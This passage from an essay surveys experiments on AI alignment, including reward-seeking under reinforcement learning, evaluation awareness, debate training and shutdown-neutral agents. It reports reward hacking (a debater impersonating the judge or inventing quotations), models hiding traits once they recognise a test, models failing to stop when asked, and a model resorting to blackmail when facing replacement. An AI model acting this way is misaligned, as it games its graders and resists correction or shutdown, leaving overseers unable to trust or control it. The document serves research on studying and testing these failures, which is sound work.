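Growth is slow when *p* is near 0 or 1 and stops when the gap closes. The gap can close because both methods improve with practice, and the method that produces more of the answers gets more practice. A method's learnability is how fast it improves. The last quantity, transfer, is how much a change on one task carries over to others.

The numbers from the previous example show how these interact. At a 60% to 40% advantage, each round of training multiplies the odds of a reward-seeking answer by 1.5. Suppose ordinary answers catch up, reaching 60%, after three rounds of practice on the same task, this practice doesn't help on other tasks, and there is enough computing power for ten rounds. The table shows the final share of reward-seeking answers, starting from 10%.

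| Use of the ten rounds | The habit carries over to other tasks | The habit does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| All on one task | 27% | 27% |
| One on each of ten tasks | 86% | 14% |

With a single task, reward-seeking grows for three rounds, until the ordinary method works just as well. With ten tasks, the model never practises the ordinary method enough on any one task for it to catch up. Reward-seeking then grows in all ten rounds if the habit carries over between tasks, but for only one round per task if it doesn't. In this example, varied training therefore favours reward-seeking only if the habit transfers better than ordinary skill does.

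The essay's own simulations varied the number of tasks, up to many, and how closely the tasks resembled each other. Each simulation ran until the shares had settled. When reward-seeking started out rarer, it took more variety for it to win. The relation was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplied the number of tasks needed by roughly the same amount.

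In December 2026, a team from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that developers could weaken the pressure behind a bad trait instead of training against the trait itself. Teun van der Weij, who led the team, had commented on drafts of the earlier essay. The framework leads to a similar prediction: for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The team checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

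The prediction about variety is the one most worth testing, because developers can vary the number of tasks directly. More variety might increase reward-seeking, or it might favour general competence so strongly that reasoning about the grader adds nothing. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. The same reader wanted the model to include the effort of working out what the grader rewards. If that effort is substantial and acting on the answer still requires ordinary skill, training may favour the ordinary skill alone. We can't tell from the o3 run which of these happens, because nobody varied its tasks while holding everything else constant.

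The essay recommends small experiments over studying existing training runs, where too many things change at once. A researcher would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a measurable advantage, then train a model to reason that way often enough for further training to select for it. The researcher would next train on each task separately, check whether the share of reward reasoning grows as the equation implies, and measure how much this habit and the ordinary skill carry over to the other tasks. Finally, the researcher would train on several tasks together. The theory would have failed, even on tasks chosen to favor it, if adding tasks did not lower the starting share from which reward-seeking takes over, although the measured transfer implied that it should.

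### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort all these measurements by changing how the model behaves. Being watched is only one influence on people in an experiment, but a reward-seeking model may act entirely on how it expects the tester to judge it.

Documents reduce this problem but don't remove it. The prompt in the promise-breaking task never mentions a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, so it gives the model less to recognise than a stated preference would. But in the transcript described earlier, the late checkpoint's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an honesty test, then ruled that out because the grader ran unit tests. If it had concluded that it was in one, it might have kept the promise to score well with a different grader, and the experiment would have underestimated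 its reward-seeking.

Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya prefer the broader concept of "metagaming", which includes reasoning about how a task is scored as well as whether it is a test. They found that metagaming emerged during a frontier training run. In a simple environment where hints about reward conflicted with direct instructions, more reinforcement learning made the model favour the hints more strongly. This agrees with the contrastive experiments, although the hints were in plain view and the model could have taken them for a test.

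If a model hides a trait whenever it recognises a test, the Price equation for how traits spread still holds exactly, but it describes only how often the trait appears in tests. Classifying answers by their written reasoning also misses anything the model doesn't write down. For example, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. Measuring internal activity may therefore help. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is more direct evidence than a correlation would be that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

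Asking a model what it would do is an even weaker test. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a questionnaire item with the situation it describes. The item tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent at that company would have to find the news in an email about a new release, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and come up with the idea of copying itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider it an open question whether answers predict actions, but they see little reason to assume that they do. The promise-breaking task avoids part of this problem because it measures whether the model actually uses the tool. However, it is much shorter than the long research projects in which reward-seeking would matter most.

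### Using false beliefs

Experimental economists would have rejected these studies because they depend on deceiving the subject. But a version without deception is hard to design. An economist can change a payoff and tell subjects the truth about it. If Højmark and colleagues had really trained one copy with a grader that rewarded comprehensions, the training would have reinforced comprehensions directly, whether or not the model had any belief about the grader. To isolate the effect of the belief, the belief has to be false, or at least unconnected to the model's actual training.

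Economists worry about subjects who doubt the experimenter, and that worry applies fully to models. If a model doubted its new beliefs, its results would be as hard to interpret as those of a student who expects a hoax. Fine-tuning helps here because the model doesn't have to take an experimenter's word for anything, and Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign of such doubt in their transcripts. They aren't sure this will last, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and suppress the behaviour that would expose it.

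Economists also worry that deceiving subjects will spoil the subject pool for later experiments. Researchers who study models can start each experiment from an original that has not been deceived. But deception could still affect later models through their training data. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which now includes papers explaining the method and a public collection of the false documents. Later models would resemble people who have only heard about deception, among whom economists found much weaker effects. However, a model may absorb far more detail about past experiments than a student hears from friends. Researchers could check this by testing whether new models recognise the documents.

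Smith's own reason for honesty was that deception is immoral. Whether that applies here depends on whether a language model can be wronged, and no result about promises or quotation marks helps answer that. Developers also have a practical reason to be honest that economists rarely faced. They may someday want a model to believe them when they describe how they will oversee it, and a record of false documents about graders gives the model a reason to doubt them.

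## Testing alignment proposals that are stated as games

Some alignment researchers design the game themselves instead of trying to find out which game a model has learned to play. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. In another, an agent earns rewards under a scheme meant to give it no reason to resist shutdown. Both proposals come with proofs. An experiment can't refute a proof, but it can show that an assumption is false, or that real players lack the skill the proof assumes they have.

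### Honest play before a weak judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems whose answers people cannot check. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents will tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

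Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are below one million and answers 78,500, which is two too many. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong figure, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add some figures and check whether one number is prime. If Alice had given the true count of 78,498, Bob would have had no error to point to.

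The paper's theorem generalises this example. A judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both agents play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. With only one agent, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof. But optimal play is a strong assumption, because Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it contains.

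Irving and colleagues tried a small version with images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six random pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. An honest player and a liar, who both saw the whole image, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant that none of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge. When the liar didn't have to name one, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves, so both sides played well. The experiment tested the claim about lying for one artificial judge. The case is favourable because a player can choose misleading pixels but can't lie about what a pixel shows.

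### Arguments that neither side can untangle

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, used people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under a new rule, the opponent could question a copy of the debater from when the statement was made, with no knowledge of the later argument. Software is easy to copy this way, but human debaters have to do some pretending. Stated probabilities caused another problem. If the honest answer is 98% and a liar says 99.99%, the liar looks more accurate 98% of the time. The researchers therefore adopted a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities on average, although Danz and colleagues' subjects often didn't respond to such a rule as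 theory predicts.

Researchers testing debate found no rule that stopped what they call obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. A quick test can prove that the number has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without doing much of the work of factoring the number.

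Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because it looks different from an honest one. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing equivalent for every physics question they had studied. The debater adds plausible sub-claims until a few false ones are hidden in a long argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, checking ten at random will find it 1% of the time. Honest arguments can be just as long, so the judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long.

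The proof of the 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so these debates did not contradict it. They tested whether the theorem is still useful when debaters have limits. Barnes and Christiano concluded that it is much less useful than they had hoped, because a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. The experiments added evidence that dishonest people can deliberately create this problem in ordinary language, on many questions.

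### New assumptions and new rules

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) changed the assumption about computing power. Each player is a program whose payoff is its chance of convincing the judge. The paper proves that the player arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if it can run for only a limited time, on certain questions that people could in principle settle by a long step-by-step procedure. The honest player can carry out the whole procedure, the opponent points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. The theorem doesn't help if a model can find the answer quickly but the procedure a person could follow has trillions of steps.

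Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the rules instead. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. With RSA-2048, the estimator could give each claim a probability of 50%. To gain from this, the prover would have to know which claim should have a higher probability, and she can't factor the number either.

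The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose an honest argument is right only if all 1,000 of its steps are right, and the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance. If the errors are independent, the argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Yet the prover can hardly win by showing that one of the figures should have been 100%. Barnes and Christiano were worried about long, fragile arguments like this one, among others, so the new rules solve only part of their problem.

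### Debates between language models

Most experiments with language models have used rules closer to those of 2018. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving an ordinary debater information that the judge lacks, as a stand-in for the better reasoning of a very capable debater. Akbir Khan and colleagues did this in 2024 by having two models that could read a passage argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who couldn't read it. Model judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate.

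In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly, but it did beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges in an earlier study often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Hiding passages from the judge is therefore a poor way to simulate debaters who are more able than the judge. A debater can settle a dispute about a hidden passage by quoting it, but one who reasons better than the judge may have nothing so simple to show.

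In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate between finished models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This condition may explain some of the mixed results.

The judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. The participants chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate readers had more room to improve because they started lower, and guessing would have given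 50%. Weighted voting among several people reached 65.3%.

Debate helped model judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. Because the researchers told each debater which side to take, the experiment tested the theory's assumption about judges but not its prediction that players will choose honesty.

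### Training on the game

To test that prediction, researchers have to train models on the game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both roles. It solved competition-style mathematics problems as Alice and criticised the solutions as Bob. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob.

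Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Within the first 30% of training, about 90% of her solutions came to contain remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she was trained against the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the two. The stability is more important than the two extra points, since developers without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

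Alice's results support the proposal better than Bob's do. Late in training, Bob rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when instructed to. His payoff encouraged this, since he earned points only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. In the 2018 game, by contrast, both agents can give the same answer.

He also found weaknesses in the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Against a weaker judge, he invented quotations. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic also learned to mislead the judge. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore seems to depend on details such as a 150-word limit, much as Smith's markets depended on letting everyone hear the bids.

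Kenton and colleagues also matched copies of the players from different stages of training to check whether they had stopped improving. Neither Alice nor Bob clearly improved after about 40% of the training, but this doesn't mean they had reached optimal play. Bob learned to judge solutions well when the researchers rewarded him directly for judging them correctly. But the judge was hard to persuade, and Bob learned slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth.

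### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

An agent with a task usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Several theorems show that agents whose preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. One condition is that preferences are complete, meaning that between any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley used such a theorem to decide which condition to give up, and chose completeness.

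In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the replacement Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent may prefer collecting four coins to two if both trajectories last an hour. If one lasts an hour and the other two hours, the agent has no preference, however many coins each offers. Lacking a preference differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would start to prefer the longer trajectory if someone added a coin to it. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent that prefers an option always chooses it, and an agent with no preference chooses at random.

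Real actions rarely fix the time of shutdown and usually only change the probability of each possible time. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent ignore its influence on those probabilities. For example, if somebody will shut the agent down at either noon or 6 p.m., the agent ignores how its actions change the chance of each. It therefore need not toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown.

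| Action | Coins if shut down at noon | Coins if shut down at 6 p.m. | Chance of lasting until 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| Disable the off switch first | 2 | 7 | 90% |

An agent that maximises its expected coins gets 5.5 by working normally and 6.5 by disabling the switch, so it disables the switch. Thornley's agent adds up the coins for each possible shutdown time without weighting them by probability. That gives 11 for working normally and 9 for disabling the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. This result depends on the agent giving up coins when it resists. If disabling the switch also earned more coins by noon, Thornley's agent might do it too.

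### Rewarding random choice

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward scheme to train such agents. They put an agent through a series of runs in the same small maze, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. The reward for a coin is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, *N* is how many earlier runs had the same length, *i* is the number of the current run, and *k* is how many lengths are possible. The researchers set λ to 0.9. If the agent chose the longer of two lengths in its first two runs, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate. The researchers prove that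 any policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length with equal probability, as players do in the solution to matching pennies, and then collects as much as possible.

They measured "neutrality", which with two lengths runs from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split, and "usefulness", the share of the coins available in the chosen length that the agent collected. Agents trained with the scheme averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents trained to collect coins in the ordinary way. This result is about the player's skill, since it shows that a simple learning method can come close to the policy that the theorem identifies.

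Designers of a real system may not know *m*, so the researchers also tried leaving it out. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that even a mixture this lopsided might prevent resistance.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to neural networks. On 200 mazes not used in training, two versions of the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and about 0.75 for usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than ordinary agents, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training mazes. The team also trained language models on written descriptions of similar choices and reported scores of 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. A 62–38 split would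 give about the same neutrality score. Foster's models, which had no such training, mostly failed to mix without a random-number tool.

In those tasks, the agent knew how long its run would be under each choice. Concluding from them that an agent would leave a real off switch alone requires further assumptions. One is that an agent with no preference between two gambles won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues defend this by comparing an agent that does so to someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They call the argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

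Cullen and colleagues later tested this step by letting the language models pay to influence when shutdown would happen. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. This is encouraging, but the theory predicts that an agent meeting all its conditions won't pay at all. Either the training was incomplete or the models don't satisfy the assumption about biased coins. Researchers could check that assumption separately with gambles unrelated to shutdown.

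### Whether agents resist for the reason the theory gives

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent following the scheme gives up too much. Suppose a run lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. Thornley's agent presses it half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand times as many coins. The usefulness score doesn't include the coins lost this way, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that counting the coins collected would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They chose their measure because they fear that the kind of agent that always takes the longer run will resist shutdown.

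Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request can change what the agent wants, as when Thorstad's dog drops, on command, something disgusting that he would otherwise rather eat. The request also warns the agent that carrying on may do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes could then prefer to shut down. Thorstad shows only that the theorem leaves open whether future agents will care enough to do so.

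Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether current models stop when asked. The team, which included Thornley, inserted stop requests into recordings of unfinished computer tasks and let the models check a digital signature to see whether each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to stop between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, 11.7% on one set. Without the signature check, that rate rose to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%.

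None of these models had been through Thornley's training, so the results don't show whether it works, but they offer some evidence about why models fail to stop. Much of the apparent resistance disappeared when models could confirm who was asking them to stop, so doubt about the request probably explains more of it than a preference for longer runs. Economists had the same problem with students who suspected a hoax. Some models kept working even after confirming the request and gave the unfinished task as their reason, which is closer to the behavior the theory describes.

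### Theories about systems that don't exist yet

Both proposals are meant for systems more capable than the people overseeing them, so test results from today's models are easy to dismiss. Defenders can blame a bad result on debaters that were too weak, or on models too inconsistent to have the preferences the proof assumes. Critics can discount a good result because a model that stops when it has no means of resisting may behave differently once it has some.

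Economists heard similar excuses, and some turned out to be partly right. Cooperation in repeated games followed the theory much better once subjects had experience, and rejections of low offers almost disappeared when the stakes were large enough. But researchers established this by giving subjects more practice and more money, whereas nobody can test an alignment proposal today on a model from ten years in the future.

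Researchers can vary the gap in strength between today's models. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice then learned to fool the judge faster, but when she could answer Bob's critique, her accuracy returned almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, measured oversight in four games between models of different strengths. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. Researchers can use trends like these to predict results for the next generation of models, then test those predictions.

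A trend can break, though, if a stronger system starts to behave strategically. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. In it, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned AI misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks. The misaligned AI would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving, so a clean record is strong evidence of alignment. But a misaligned AI that recognises tests can behave well in all of them. If it does, a clean record leaves the odds at 50–50, and more tests of the same kind won't change that.

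This is the best argument for developing theory ahead of the evidence. The evidence may become misleading when it matters most, and analysing the game shows how to fix this. If the AI can't tell a test from real use, it has to behave the same way in both, so the tests become informative again. Theorists also correctly predicted early on that AI systems might try to preserve themselves. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a simulated scenario in which it was about to be replaced.

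The argument against relying on theory alone is that a long chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step, and without experiments nobody may notice. Thorstad gives the example of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which implies that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, however strangely that goal applies to new cases. Current models don't learn like that. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The theorem is valid, but evidence from existing systems gives good reason to doubt its assumption. Researchers can therefore use existing systems to test a theory's assumptions, even when those systems are too weak to test its conclusion.

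Experiments can also show whether a theory becomes more accurate as systems improve. For debate, Elasky and colleagues' condition gives a threshold that researchers can measure beforehand by comparing how well the critic and the judge recognise correct answers. Another possible measure is how often a model makes self-defeating choices. Thornley argues that capable agents won't accept a loss to bias a coin they have just chosen to toss, because training will remove such habits. If so, models that make fewer self-defeating choices in ordinary gambles should, after the same training, also accept a loss less often to change when they shut down.
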